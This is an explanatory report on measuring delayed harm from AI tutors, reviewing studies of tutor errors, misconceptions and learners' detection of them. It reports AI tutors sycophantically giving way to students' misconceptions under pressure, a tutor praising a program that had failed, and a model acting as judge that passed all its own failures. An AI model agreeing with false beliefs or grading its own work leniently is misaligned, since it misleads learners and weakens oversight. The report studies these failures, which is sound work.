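# Measuring the Delayed Effects of AI Tutors on What Learners Believe

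## What a delayed harm to belief is, and why ordinary tests miss it

An AI tutor is a conversational system that explains material to a learner, asks questions or gives feedback on answers. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to write a plausible reply. It can do much of a human tutor's job. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an entrance test for American graduate schools. The AI tutors planned the lesson, taught by typed conversation and wrote the practice problems. Like teachers and textbooks, AI tutors get things wrong. They may state something false or agree with a false belief the learner already holds.

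Many of these errors probably do no harm, because the learner spots or forgets them, but others may persist. A delayed harm to belief is a false belief that a tutor caused or strengthened and that comes to light only weeks or months later, in an exam, a harder course or a job, when nobody remembers the conversation behind it. Nobody knows how often this happens. In March 2026, Axios' *OpenAI tests ChatGPT's human learning impact* reported that no longitudinal study (one that follows the same people over time) had yet shown how generative AI affects learning, and that OpenAI had just released a framework for measuring it.

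The false beliefs in question are misconceptions, which a learner applies consistently. Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1994), in *Misconceptions Reconceived*, use the word for a conception that "produces a systematic pattern of errors", which sets it apart from a slip, a guess or a gap in knowledge. In one of their examples, college students read that four people order cheesecake for every five who order strudel, and write 4C = 5S, where C and S are the numbers of orders. The correct equation is 5C = 4S. One such answer could be a slip, but students make the same reversal whether the relation is given as a sentence, a picture or a table of data, which looks much more like a belief about how equations work.

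### Four things that can go wrong

A *seeded misconception* is one that the learner did not hold before the tutor presented it. Tutor errors that might do this are easy to imagine but a bit harder to find in practice. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) lists the most common errors in a language model's feedback on German statistics exams. The model corrected a student who had written "30 cent", explaining that the right figure was 0.3021 euro. It wrongly told another student that the calculation used the wrong table. Feedback like this is bad, but it is more likely to confuse a student than to seed a misconception. To seed one, the tutor has to present something general and false that the learner can use again on other problems.

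A *reinforced misconception* is one that the learner already held and that the tutor confirmed or failed to correct. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tests whether a tutor will confirm a misconception under pressure. A simulated student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student then pushes for agreement, for example by citing class notes or pleading not to hear that the answer is wrong. Both models tested showed some sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Reinforcement is harder to attribute to a tutor than seeding, since the learner might have kept the belief anyway.

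Another case is *knowledge never gained*, where the learner has no false belief but hasn't learned the material. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarizes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with 994 students. Students with a plain GPT-4 assistant did 48% better during practice, then scored 17% below the control group once the assistant was removed. In *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026), students with earlier access to AI support got higher homework scores but had no detectable advantage on the next exam, which they took without it. By contrast, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), AI access during a learning session raised test scores, and some of the gain remained a week later. None of these score differences show whether the weaker students lacked the knowledge or held a false belief, because a low score is equally consistent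 with both.

The remaining outcome is *overconfidence*, which can accompany any of the others. *Statistical Rituals* (Gigerenzer, 2018) describes a survey of 4,713 American doctors in training. Of these, 46% accepted a false statement about statistical tests, while 63% rated their own statistical literacy as adequate and 8% as excellent. At least 17% therefore accepted the false statement and rated their literacy as adequate or better. The survey did not involve AI tutors, but it illustrates why overconfidence matters, since people who think they understand something have little reason to look it up.

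Kasneci and Kasneci group most of this under the term *educational safety*, which they define as how far a tutor in real use avoids making durable misconceptions, misplaced confidence or overreliance on the tutor more likely. They record the objection that polite agreement is a matter of product quality, and that calling it a safety problem dilutes the word "safety". The choice of label makes little difference to the measurement. The word "durable" matters more, because it makes the definition a claim about months, while their benchmark scores a reply that comes one turn after the student pushes back. They acknowledge that they do not show that failures on the benchmark cause lasting misconceptions, and they call for controlled or longitudinal studies of learners to find out.

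### Why the harm appears late

The simplest explanation is that nobody tested for the belief. Evaluations of AI tutors tend to test what was just taught, soon after the teaching. In *StudentBench*, students took a test, spent an hour with a tutor and then took a second test with different questions; the outcome was the change in the percentage they got right. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) describes a tutor for schools whose developers guided their work by measures such as whether a student gets the next item right. They raised that figure by 10% after more than 40 experiments in five months. This is a sensible way to find out whether a change to the tutor helps with the current exercise, but it won't detect a false belief the learner picked up from the tutor if the next item doesn't test it.

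A learner can also pass a well-aimed test and fail it later. John Smith and colleagues describe misconceptions that persist after students learn the correct approach. While a student remembers both, they may well give the correct answer. Memory research on corrections suggests that the correct answer can fade faster than the error. If it does, a student who answered correctly in October can answer wrongly in March without having seen the false statement again.

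A false belief may also do no damage until a later topic depends on it. Many young children read the equals sign as an instruction to work out the answer. For 8 + 4 = __ that reading gives 12, which is correct, and it keeps giving correct answers through much of arithmetic. It fails at 8 + 4 = __ + 5, where a child with this belief tends to write 12 again, and it is not much use for 3x + 2 = x + 10, where the sign means that the two sides are equal. Percival Matthews and Lynn Fuchs found that understanding of the sign in Grade 2 predicts later algebra skills (BOLD, *Understanding of the equal sign in Grade 2 predicts later algebra skills*). That is a correlation, and few studies have looked at cause, but it is easy to see how the belief could hinder a child in algebra after years of correct answers.

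These explanations call for different remedies. A question that targets the belief on the day of the lesson would catch the equals-sign error and most of the errors that nobody thought to test. It would miss the student whose correct answer is going to fade, because that student still answers correctly that day. Only a delayed test, taken without AI help weeks or months after the tutoring, can catch the fading.

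### What a total score leaves out

Delaying the test isn't enough, though, if it yields only a total score. Suppose two students each get 30 questions out of 40 right. One missed ten questions scattered across the course, while the other missed ten because of a single false belief. The total doesn't show which student holds the false belief.

*Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory* (Smith, Louis and colleagues, 2019) criticizes most analyses in its own field, physics education, for treating all wrong answers alike. Researchers in the field have collected tens of thousands of answer sheets from multiple-choice tests whose distractors (the wrong options) often match beliefs that students are known to hold. Most analyses count only how many answers are right, which can discard a lot of information. In the paper's data from a test on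 force and motion, 32% of responses to the first question were correct and 66% were the same wrong option. Recording only that 68% were wrong hides the fact that nearly all of those students gave the same wrong answer.

Students can also give right answers while holding a false belief. Some middle-school students compare decimals by ignoring the point and reading each as a whole number. This leads them to judge 3.671 to be greater than 3.4, which happens to be right, but also to judge 3.15 to be greater than 3.4. They would get full marks on a test where the longer decimal was always greater.

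Total scores can also hide a misconception. If a tutor improves a learner's grasp of ten topics but introduces a misconception in an eleventh, the learner's total score will rise and the tutor will look successful. The tutor may have done more good than harm, but the learner still has the misconception.

### Settled matters only

All of this assumes that someone can say which answer is wrong. Kasneci and Kasneci pair every misconception in their benchmark with a "standard truth", the answer that an introductory course would treat as correct. "False" here means false in the setting in which the learner is studying. For example, in a course on Newtonian mechanics, a student who defends a mistake about everyday motion by bringing in relativity is still wrong.

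Even in technical subjects, the answer key needs checking. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistical results. Some studies used unclear questions or questions with no correct option, and some had an official answer that was wrong. A researcher who used such a question to look for misconceptions caused by a tutor would wrongly attribute misconceptions to some well-taught students.

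The methods here apply only to questions with settled answers, so contested opinions need different ones. If students talk to an AI tutor about whether to raise the minimum wage and come away favoring an increase, there is no answer key to mark them against. Counting those who changed their minds as having a misconception would assume an answer to the political question. A study of persuasion and balance could instead measure how far and in which direction their views moved, and whether the tutor presented the opposing arguments fairly.

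### From exposure to expression

For a tutor's false statement to do delayed harm, four things have to happen in order.

1. *Exposure*: the learner receives a particular false or misleading statement from the tutor.
2. *Uptake*: the learner accepts the statement, and shows it by using it soon afterwards.
3. *Persistence*: the learner still holds the belief weeks or months later.
4. *Expression*: the belief comes out in something observable, such as an exam answer, a piece of homework or a decision at work.

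The chain can break at any point. A learner may skim past the sentence, disbelieve it, forget it, or hold it for life and never face a question that depends on it. The evidence for each link comes from a different source. Conversation logs can show exposure, or at least that the sentence appeared on the learner's screen. Measuring uptake requires a question or an exercise shortly afterwards. Researchers have to infer persistence from what the learner expresses on a delayed test, and a learner who doesn't express a belief may still hold it.

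The chain works a little differently for a reinforced misconception, because the learner already held the belief before the tutor said anything. Any harm comes from the belief persisting when, without the tutor's agreement, the learner might have dropped it by spring. Failure to gain knowledge falls outside the chain because it requires no false statement.

### An invented example

Suppose 20,000 students take introductory statistics with the same AI tutor, and the tutor tells 1,000 of them that a p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. In Gigerenzer's survey, 46% of the doctors accepted this incorrect definition.

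A null hypothesis is usually the dull explanation of some data, such as that a drug does nothing or a coin is fair. Stark (2016) describes it as the explanation the researcher is assessing. The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if that explanation, along with the other assumptions behind the calculation, were correct. For example, a fair coin tossed five times has a 1 in 32 chance of landing heads every time. If only an excess of heads counts as extreme, five heads gives a p-value of about 0.03 against the hypothesis that the coin is fair.

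A p-value of 0.03 for a coin that lands heads five times in a row doesn't mean the coin has a 3% chance of being fair. Suppose a bag holds 1,000 coins, of which 990 are fair and 10 have heads on both sides, and each coin is tossed five times. About 31 of the fair coins will come up heads every time, and so will all 10 of the two-headed ones. A coin that gave five heads therefore has roughly a three in four chance of being fair. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) put this mistake first in their list of 25 misinterpretations in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. They point out that the calculation *assumes* the hypothesis is true, so its result can't be the probability that the hypothesis is true.

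Statisticians argue about whether and how to use p-values, and at least one journal has banned statistical tests, so a tutor that urges students to give up p-values is taking a side in a debate. But the tutor in the example made a mistake, and there is no real dispute about its statement. The American Statistical Association rejects it in a list of six principles, which the Psychonomic Society's *The American Statistical Association statement on p-values* reproduces.

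Six months after the course, 40% of the exposed students hold the false belief, as do 30% of the other 19,000. The 30% is the background prevalence, the share of learners who would hold the misconception even without the tutor's error. That figure is plausible, since Gigerenzer reports a German study in which 32% of 44 psychology students who had passed two statistics courses believed that a significant result gives the probability of the null hypothesis.

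In total, 6,100 students hold the misconception: 400 of the exposed students and 5,700 of the rest. If the exposed students had held it at the same rate as the others, the total would have been 6,000. So if the tutor caused the whole gap, its error gave 100 more students the misconception and raised the share in the cohort (everyone who took the course with the tutor) from 30% to 30.5%. Attributing the whole gap to the tutor is a big assumption, because the students who asked it about p-values may have been the ones who already found them confusing, in which case some of the gap would have been there anyway.

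The final 40% also doesn't show at which step in the chain most learners avoided the false belief. About 300 of the exposed students would have held it regardless, which leaves 700 whom the tutor could have misled. Perhaps 350 of them accepted the statement and 250 later dropped it, or perhaps only 120 accepted it and 20 dropped it. Either way there are 100 extra believers at six months, but in the first case students need help remembering the correct definition, and in the second they need help noticing the error at the time.

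Suppose these students take a final exam of 40 equally weighted questions, one of which depends on the meaning of a p-value, and all 100 get that question wrong as a result. Each of them loses 2.5 percentage points, but the average for the whole cohort falls by only 0.0125 of a point.

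## How false content enters a tutoring conversation

The first link in the chain is exposure to false content. A tutor can expose a learner to it by stating something false, but also by marking a right answer wrong, identifying the wrong step as the error, oversimplifying, agreeing with a mistake or leaving out important information. A search of the conversation logs for false sentences will find only some of these cases.

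### False statements

In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) tested a voice tutor on Scratch, a programming language in which children snap blocks together. One task was to make a starfish follow the arrow keys. The tutor said the block "point in direction minus 90" belonged under the down arrow, but that block points the starfish left. A learner who follows this advice discovers the error as soon as the starfish goes the wrong way.

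In statistics, students see nothing on the screen that shows an explanation is wrong. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, the study of feedback on a German mock exam, found that eight of 2,389 messages confused ordinal variables (categories with an order, such as school grades) with nominal ones (categories without an order, such as eye color). This error is rare, but a student could repeat it on later problems, so it is more likely to cause a misconception than most of the errors in the study.

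### Wrong feedback on a correct answer

An AI tutor can introduce false content by marking a correct answer wrong, such as rejecting 0.5 because the answer key has 2/4. *Beyond Final Answers* (2025) found errors of this kind when one language model checked another's answers against those of a math tutoring program. The checker graded 25 responses (6.3%) incorrectly, for reasons such as an unsimplified fraction or an asterisk used for multiplication. A confident student will probably ignore such a mistake, but a less confident one may abandon a method that works.

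In the German exam, though, about 2.6% of the feedback on correct answers contained an error, compared with 11% of the feedback on incorrect ones. This makes sense, because when an answer is wrong, the tutor also has to work out what went wrong.

### Misdiagnosed mistakes

Another Scratch task was to make a cat walk in a square. In one exchange, the tutor suggested looking closely at how the "move 10 steps" block fitted into the loop, but that block was correct and the mistake was somewhere else. A learner who trusts the tutor may break the part of the program that worked and get the wrong idea of what it does.

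Noticing a mistake seems to be easier than locating it. In *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026), an automated grader credited four commercial models with noticing the student's mistake in 91.5% to 100% of cases, but with locating it in only 72.5% to 78%. Models do better at locating mistakes in tidy, typed work with a single error. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) gave thirteen models typed solutions to problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. Each solution had one planted error, and the models named the faulty step at least 90% of the time. The error was nearly always in the first or second step, which made it easier to guess.

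Tests run by researchers can understate how often a tutor misses learners' errors. Before bringing in children, Jacobs and colleagues had a researcher plant errors in Scratch programs, describe each one to the tutor and ask for help in a quiet room. The tutor missed the error in 15.7% of the replies where there was one to address. When 23 children aged 9 to 13 worked on the same set of tasks, it missed the error in 61.5% of such replies. Google had updated the model in between, so the children may not account for the whole difference. Some of these misses were harmless because the tutor was discussing something else, but others were not. When one child said that the program hadn't worked at all, the tutor replied, "Wonderful! Now we have programmed the square."

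### Simplifications that mislead at the next level

A seven-year-old asks what 3 − 5 is, and the tutor answers that you can't take a bigger number from a smaller one. This is reasonable for a class that knows only whole numbers from zero up, but it becomes false when the class learns about negative numbers. By then, the child may have relied on it for years.

Teachers deliberately leave out exceptions when they teach a rule, and a tutor that included every exception would be useless. These simplifications make measurement harder because they are true within the learner's current course, so a reviewer who checks the log against that course will pass them. Only a question from the next level can show whether the learner has applied the rule too broadly.

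Some simplifications are too crude even for the task at hand. Jacobs and colleagues classified 19.1% of the tutor's turns with the children as imprecise or misleading by omission. For example, the tutor explained walking in a square as going straight four times, without mentioning turning at the corners.

### Agreement with the learner's error

Suppose a student says that heavier objects always fall faster. The tutor explains that without air resistance they fall at the same rate. The student replies that this contradicts their notes, and the tutor tells them to follow their notes for this class. The student still has the misconception, and now the tutor appears to support it as well as the notes.

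Kasneci and Kasneci's benchmark, EduFrameTrap, tests for this. It has 360 misconception families, 60 in each of six subjects: mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. Each family contains a misconception, the correct answer, a reason a student might give for the mistake and an advanced setting in which the mistake might look right. One language model wrote the families and another checked them.

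The simulated student states each misconception at three levels of confidence, from "Maybe I'm wrong, but I think" to "I'm pretty sure". After the tutor replies, the student applies one of three kinds of pressure. That gives nine dialogues per family and 3,240 in all. Kasneci and Kasneci kept 252 families for the final test and ran the dialogues for those families with two models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tutor gave way in 14.1% of the 4,529 usable replies to the student's pressure, which includes blurring the correction as well as dropping it.

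The two models had almost the same overall rate, 14.2% for GPT-5.2 and 14.0% for Claude, but different weak points:

| Pressure | What the student does | GPT-5.2 gives way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of context | Brings up an advanced setting where the claim might hold | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | Cites notes or exam preparation | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Emotional | Pleads not to hear that the answer is wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

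The student's confidence made little difference to how often GPT-5.2 gave way. Claude gave way most often to tentative students who changed the context (27.0%, compared with 12.3% and 14.3% at the higher levels of confidence), though one might expect assertive students to be harder to resist. The failures also clustered by subject. GPT-5.2 gave way in 28.6% of economics dialogues under emotional pressure, and Claude in 30.2% of chemistry dialogues with a change of context.

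These figures depend heavily on who judges the replies. GPT-5.2 and Claude each judged every reply, and Kasneci and Kasneci settled the disagreements by hand. GPT-5.2 gave way 322 times under the final labels, but as a judge it flagged none of those replies. The main reason seems to be a lenient threshold, since it also flagged only 5.3% of Claude's replies, compared with 14.0% under the final labels. A reply that reassures the student, hedges and half-concedes the point can look like tactful teaching, and GPT-5.2 passed most replies of this sort. But it flagged over a third of Claude's failures and none of its own, so leniency towards its own style may also have played a part, as the training that leads a model to write soft answers could easily lead it to rate them highly.

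The true rate may be higher than 14.1%. Kasneci and Kasneci also checked a random sample of replies that both judges had passed, and reclassified 10 of 98 as failures. If the same share holds for all such replies, the overall rate is closer to 23%, though a sample of 98 leaves a lot of room for error. The benchmark tests only the tutor's replies and has no human learners, so it doesn't show lasting harm.

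Newer models have since replaced both of those tested. The closest thing to an update is *TrussTutor-Bench*, from October 2026, which included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. It tests the reverse situation, in which the student's work is correct but the student insists that it is wrong, citing friends, a professor and the answer key. Apostolakis and colleagues measured how often each model rejected correct work on problems it had solved. The rate was 1.6% for Gemini 4 Argon, 25.5% for the older Gemini 3.1 Pro and 50% for GLM-5.3-Flash, a model with downloadable weights. Skill at the subject did not do much to prevent this error. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions.

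The best recent models resist this kind of pressure well, and a student's risk depends a lot on which model the school or the student pays for. These results are weaker evidence about misconceptions, because a model could defend correct work and still agree with a false belief. The test also didn't include a neutral version of the student's question, so some of the rejections may have been unrelated to pressure.

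A tutor can also accept an error when nobody is pressing it to. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, gave the free version of ChatGPT organic chemistry results in five separate conversations, each with a different planted error. ChatGPT missed two of the five at first. One was a wrong unit that changed the scale of the experiment. ChatGPT used it in a coherent calculation and concluded that the peroxide ran out first and limited the yield. When Lavinda added that a teaching assistant had seen something wrong, without saying what, ChatGPT found both errors. It then corrected the unit but kept the conclusion about the peroxide, which was no longer true. One conversation per error is too few to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that a tutor can admit a mistake and still keep a false conclusion that it drew from it.

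### What agreement does to novices

The best evidence that a chatbot's agreement affects real people comes from *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty prediction models, each with the help of a different chatbot. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's apparent misconceptions, but the researchers instructed only one to be agreeable. Students had 10 to 15 minutes per task.

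With the less agreeable chatbot, students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement in the faulty model's score. With the agreeable one, they achieved 4.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Students asked questions containing misconceptions at similar rates in both conditions, but they then relied on the chatbot unhelpfully in 47.4% of interactions with the agreeable version and 3% with the other.

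Before and after each task, the students also rated twelve statements about it as true or false and said how confident they were. The less agreeable chatbot moved their wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the agreeable one did not change them significantly. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly between the two chatbots. In this report's terms, the agreeable chatbot reinforced wrong beliefs by failing to correct them, but the experiment doesn't show that its agreement made them stronger.

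The study used a deliberately agreeable chatbot, so the effect of an ordinary tutor is probably smaller. The second quiz came minutes after the conversation, so it measured immediate belief rather than persistence. Most students (71%) did not notice that one chatbot was more agreeable.

### One-sided framing

A student asks what is good about the median as an average. The tutor correctly replies that extreme values barely affect it, that it is easy to explain, and that it suits skewed data such as incomes. Because the tutor never mentions what the mean is good for, the student concludes that the median is always better.

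Agreeable tutors are likely to leave out alternatives to a learner's belief, since the learner's question already leans one way. Students in the *Invisible Saboteurs* experiment rated the less agreeable chatbot higher for helping them consider alternative ideas. One said the agreeable version "just said my thoughts are right" and offered no alternatives because nobody asked for any. Bo and colleagues point out that a chatbot can support a user's belief simply by not suggesting a better one. A reviewer who checks the log sentence by sentence will miss this omission.

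### Error rates in real tutoring

The lowest published rate of factual errors comes from a trial in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025, reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025). LearnLM, a model adapted for teaching, drafted messages to students on Eedi's math platform. Human tutors approved, edited or replaced every draft before a student saw it. They identified factual errors in five of the 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%.

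None of the five drafts stated a false general rule. One contained stray Chinese characters, another asked for three numbers when there were two, and the other three garbled what the student had said. For example, one student had apparently chosen "impossible" as the answer, and the draft repeated it as "certain". The errors would have confused students, but it is hard to see how any of them could cause a misconception.

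There are reasons to expect a higher rate elsewhere. The reviewers found the five errors while going through the drafts that tutors had changed, so the count would miss a false statement that a tutor approved. The system also gave LearnLM the question, the student's answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it. And its instructions were to ask guiding questions, which contain fewer claims that could be false. In other settings the rates are much higher:

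| Study | Tutor and setting | What the tutor had to go on | Messages or turns with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM team and Eedi | LearnLM, British school math, 2025 | Question, student's answer, explanation of the misconception | 5 of 3,617 drafts (0.1%) |
| *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* | GPT-4, German university statistics, 2024 | Question, student's answer, correct solution | 167 of 2,389 (7%) |
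| Jacobs and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash with voice, German school programming, 2025 | Task description, view of the screen | 199 of 1,170 (17%) |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. The German statistics study counted anything that might confuse a first-year student, while the Scratch figure includes only central factual errors. All three models are also old. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that a tutor's accuracy depends on the subject and the information it has, as well as on the model. The Scratch rate amounts to almost nine central errors per child in a 45-minute session. Some of these errors are easy to recover from. In one, the tutor said the "repeat" block was among the blue ones, and a child who couldn't find it there would soon look elsewhere.

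### Why a benchmark rate is not a rate per lesson

The 14.1% from EduFrameTrap is how often a tutor gives way when a student holds a misconception, states it and pushes back against a correction. To get a rate per lesson, one would have to multiply this figure by how often that situation arises. If it arose once in 20 lessons, the tutor would give way in about 0.7% of lessons.

Nobody has measured that frequency in ordinary use, but it may be low. In the Scratch sessions, the children corrected the tutor in 54 of 1,216 spoken prompts, a count that includes complaints about its pace. The benchmark uses all three kinds of pressure equally, but a school whose students mostly plead for reassurance would see a different rate from one whose students mostly quote their notes.

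The 14.1% figure could also underestimate how often students hear something false, because it leaves out errors the tutor makes without pressure, including mistakes in its first reply. A tutor could resist all pushback and still teach the wrong definition of a p-value to a student who never questions it.

### When thousands of learners share one tutor

The same average error rate can have very different consequences depending on how the errors are spread. Suppose first that 100 human tutors teach 20,000 statistics students, 200 each, and that each tutor independently has a 5% chance of teaching the wrong definition of a p-value. On average, five tutors will get it wrong and 1,000 students will hear the error, with a standard deviation of about 440 students.

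Now suppose that one AI tutor teaches all 20,000 students, with a 5% chance that it gets the definition wrong for everyone. The average number of students taught the wrong definition is still 1,000, but the actual number is either zero or 20,000, so the standard deviation is ten times as large.

Both cases are simplified. Human tutors share some errors, since they learn from the same textbooks and some hold the same misconceptions. An AI tutor words its answers differently each time, and may make a mistake with one student and not the next. But some evidence suggests that its errors repeat. In the German exam, 70 students answered 38 questions. One question produced 34 faulty messages, another produced 30, and 13 produced none. In the question with 30, a variable recorded only whether a household had children, and GPT-4 kept explaining it as the *number* of children. No comparable count exists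 for human tutors, so the claim that their errors vary more is an inference from the fact that they are different people.

Repetition makes an error easier to find in some ways. If thousands of students pick up the same false belief, they will tend to choose the same wrong answer, and a single well-written question can reveal it. If a hundred tutors each made a different mistake, testing for all of them would take a hundred questions. Once someone has spotted a repeated error in one conversation, they can also search the logs for other instances of it.

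If a whole course uses the same AI tutor and it teaches a wrong definition, there may be no other students to compare the class with, so a poor result makes the topic look hard. An error by one human tutor is easier to notice because that tutor's 200 students do worse on the question than everyone else's, and somebody may ask why. Finding the cause of the AI tutor's poor result means comparing its students with those who used a different tutor or took the course before the AI tutor was introduced.

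Because a tutor can repeat the same mistake to many students, reading a few messages on every question is a better check than reading many messages on one. A reviewer who read the feedback to all 70 students on one of the 13 clean questions in the German exam would have seen no factual errors and might have concluded that the tutor was reliable. Reading two randomly chosen messages on each of the 38 questions would have taken about the same effort and had roughly a nine in ten chance of finding at least one of the two most repeated mistakes. It is also unsafe to have the same model check its own work, since GPT-5.2 passed all 322 of its own failures.

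## Whether learners notice a tutor's errors and accept them

A tutor's error may not harm a learner who notices it. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how often learners notice errors by planting some in a statistics chatbot and counting how many of the errors learners reported.

### Planted errors in a statistics chatbot

The team built a chatbot for introductory statistics and put it in a learning environment like an online course platform's. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topic the learner was studying. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and consulted the chatbot when they wanted. They could check its answers with an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers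 offered a small bonus to encourage reports.

Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's university, reports that learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error. They were paid to catch errors, an incentive students at home rarely have. On the same practice problems, learners who encountered errors averaged 25 to 30%, while a control group with an error-free chatbot averaged 60 to 66%.

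Some learners may have noticed an error and not bothered to press the button, but the fall in accuracy suggests that this was not typical. The researchers used statistical methods to estimate the errors' effect. The design was quasi-experimental, which normally means the groups could differ in ways other than the errors, but a gap of 30 points or more would be hard to explain by such differences alone.

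This result measures immediate uptake. Learners answered the practice problems in the same session, with the chatbot still available, so a wrong answer shows that they used the false statement. But some of them may have copied the chatbot's answer without forming a belief that would last until the next day. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered learners' self-efficacy, their confidence that they could do the work.

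Even experts miss many errors when their task is to check for them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which the researchers had falsified. The experts caught 44% of the false ratings and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ones. They caught larger errors more often, detecting 29% of ratings that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Judging a rating isn't much like learning statistics, but there is little reason to expect novices to do better at the harder job of noticing a tutor's errors while they learn.

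Planted errors may also differ from the ones chatbots make on their own. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) covers 315 quiz conversations between students and ChatGPT. Students followed incorrect advice to a wrong answer in 13 of them, and in nine they ignored incorrect advice and answered correctly. Outside education, participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's wrong first answer in nine of 13 cases. Based on these very small samples, people seem to resist more than 15% of ordinary errors. They may not have detected those errors, though, since someone who already knows the answer can ignore the chatbot without checking anything.

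### Why learners miss errors

Many of Li's participants checked the chatbot's answers against what they already knew, and saw no need to look further if they found no conflict. This works for someone who knows the subject, but a beginner may have no belief that conflicts with the error. For learners with a misconception, this method is worse than not checking, because it leads them to accept errors that match the misconception and doubt correct answers that contradict it.

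*Invisible Saboteurs*, an experiment by Bo and colleagues with agreeable and less agreeable chatbots, describes a student who believed that a prediction model couldn't be overfitting (learning the quirks of its training data) because it had only six features. The less agreeable chatbot corrected this. The student ignored the correction and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had said overfitting was a problem.

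Other learners in the statistics experiment assumed that the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. Li points out that chatbots sound eloquent and confident, which makes them seem competent. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often.

People with little experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors, while the larger drops in practice accuracy were among women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics. With 177 participants split into this many groups, these differences are less certain than the main result. The finding about experience has some support from Bo and colleagues, who found that the agreeable chatbot did less damage to the beliefs of students who often used language models.

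Noticing an error doesn't always make a learner more careful. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students who noticed a mistake by a human or AI tutor thought less of the tutor, but they usually explained the mistake away or played it down. One student said that some code removed everything except strings from a list, and the AI tutor agreed, though the code actually removed the strings. The student realized this only on seeing the model answers, and remarked that "AI doesn't remember a lot, I guess."

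### When all the feedback was wrong

A trial of math feedback seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups that all worked on the same twelve problems. One group received accurate feedback from a language model, a second received feedback that contained errors half the time, a third received feedback that always contained errors, and the fourth received no feedback. The researchers measured how much learners' scores changed on identical questions asked before and after each lesson.

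Learners who received entirely erroneous feedback improved significantly more than those who received none, as did learners who received accurate feedback. Steinbach and colleagues report no such gain for learners whose feedback was half wrong.

The researchers suggest that learners in the all-wrong group detected the errors and thought harder as a result. These learners spent more time on the task and were more confused than those without feedback, and learners who received more errors rated the feedback as less accurate. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary how long people spent, so they can't show that the extra time caused the gain. The questions were also identical before and after, so it's hard to know whether learners could have solved a new problem.

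### How both results could hold

In their experiments, Li's team looked at the answers learners gave while they had a misleading source at hand, whereas Steinbach's team looked at whether scores rose over a lesson. A learner could copy a chatbot's mistake on one problem and still learn something from the session.

Some of the errors may also have been easier to detect than others. If a tutor claims that x = 5 solves 2x + 3 = 11, a learner can put 5 into the equation and see that the left side equals 13. A beginner who is given a false definition of a p-value has no such quick check and has to find a reliable source and understand it.

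How often a tutor is wrong could also matter. Learners soon notice when a tutor is wrong every time and can stop relying on it, but occasional errors among good answers are harder to catch. This would explain why the half-wrong feedback, rather than the all-wrong feedback, failed to produce a clear gain. It would also make the all-wrong group a poor guide to real tutoring, where most messages contain no factual error. However, the lack of a significant gain in one group is weak evidence that half-wrong feedback is worse.

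Prior knowledge only partly explains how a tutor's errors affect learners. In Li's study, less knowledgeable learners had larger drops in accuracy. In the math trial, learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognizing wrong feedback, but prior knowledge did not significantly change how the feedback affected their gains.

Another possibility is that many novices learn little from explanations, whether right or wrong. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), an online experiment with learners who knew little about the topic, explaining the correct answer did not reliably improve learning over simply showing it, though learners rated explanations as more effective. If a novice barely uses an explanation, an error in it can't do much harm. This would explain the lack of harm in the math trial, but not why learners did better there than with no feedback.

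An experiment could separate these explanations by varying, within one group of learners, how often the tutor makes errors and how easy they are to check. Until then, the safest reading is that obvious errors can be harmless or even useful, but learners will probably accept a believable error on an unfamiliar topic.

### Warning learners that the tutor can be wrong

Many chatbots already display a notice that they can make mistakes. *Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested a stronger version in a Canadian university database course. Students answered a difficult question alone, then revised their answer with a GPT-4 tutor. For some students, the tutor ended its replies with a reminder to check its accuracy. Of the 199 students who completed the assignment, 188 talked to the tutor.

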